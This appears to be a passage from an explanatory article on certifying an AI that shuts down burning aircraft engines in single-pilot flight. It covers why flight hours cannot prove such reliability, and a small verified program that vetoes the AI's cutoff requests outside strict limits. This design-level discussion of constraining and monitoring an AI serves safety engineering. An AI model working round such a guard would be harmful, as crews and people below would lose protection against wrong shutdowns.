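Cargo flights might be the next stage. Harris reports suggestions that single-pilot cargo flights could begin in the early 2030s, with passenger flights later that decade. In the same review, a Boeing research executive expects freight to come first and thinks it would take a "couple of decades" before passengers were willing to fly this way. Starting with freight would expose fewer people to an unproven system, though the crew and people under the flight path would still be at risk. Large freighters must meet the same design standard as passenger aircraft, so the billion-hour limit would not change.

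Cargo flights would provide little statistical data. A fleet of 100 freighters, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would have about eight relevant engine failures a year. If the flight deck were empty for ten minutes of each ten-hour flight, only one in 60 of those failures would happen during an absence, which is one every seven or eight years. Years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the machine picks the right engine. The flights could still reveal problems with alarms, doors and crew habits quite quickly.

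### Can limits take the place of samples?

This difficulty is older than AI. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability of life-critical software by testing it, because the tests would take too long. Showing directly that a system causes fewer than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours would require about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The fleet of 500 jets would need 1,500 years to fly that many hours.

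For conventional software, regulators rely on the development process and the design of the whole system. The equivalent for an AI shutdown is to limit what the AI can do. The AI could examine the engines and request a shutdown, but a small fixed program would control the fuel valve and reject any request outside strict limits. That program might allow a cutoff only if both fire detector loops on that engine detected a fire and the other engine was producing thrust. It might also block any second cutoff.

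Engineers can prove mathematically that a short program obeys such limits for every combination of inputs, which flight testing cannot do. They do not need to understand why the AI made its request. Suppose the AI picks the wrong engine in 1% of failures and the fixed program fails to block one wrong request in 1,000. If those errors are independent, the wrong engine is shut down once in 100,000 failures, which is better than the one in 20,000 that the empty-seat calculation required.

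However, a limit can only prevent actions. If the AI fails to notice a fire, the fixed program receives no request to check, and the engine keeps burning unless the designer also lets the program act by itself. A ban on a second cutoff would also mean that a fire in the remaining engine had to burn until a pilot arrived.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a research review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, in-flight monitoring and limits built into the design each cover only part of what a regulator needs. For an engine shutdown, proof could cover the fixed program and silent running could measure false requests, but neither would show how the AI handles a failure its designers did not foresee.

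The proof would also depend on the sensors being right. It could establish that the program never closes a valve unless both loops report fire, but hot air leaking from a duct can heat both loops and make them report a fire that isn't there. A manufacturer would need to know how often this happens. Data on this should exist, because airlines have been recording false fire warnings for decades.
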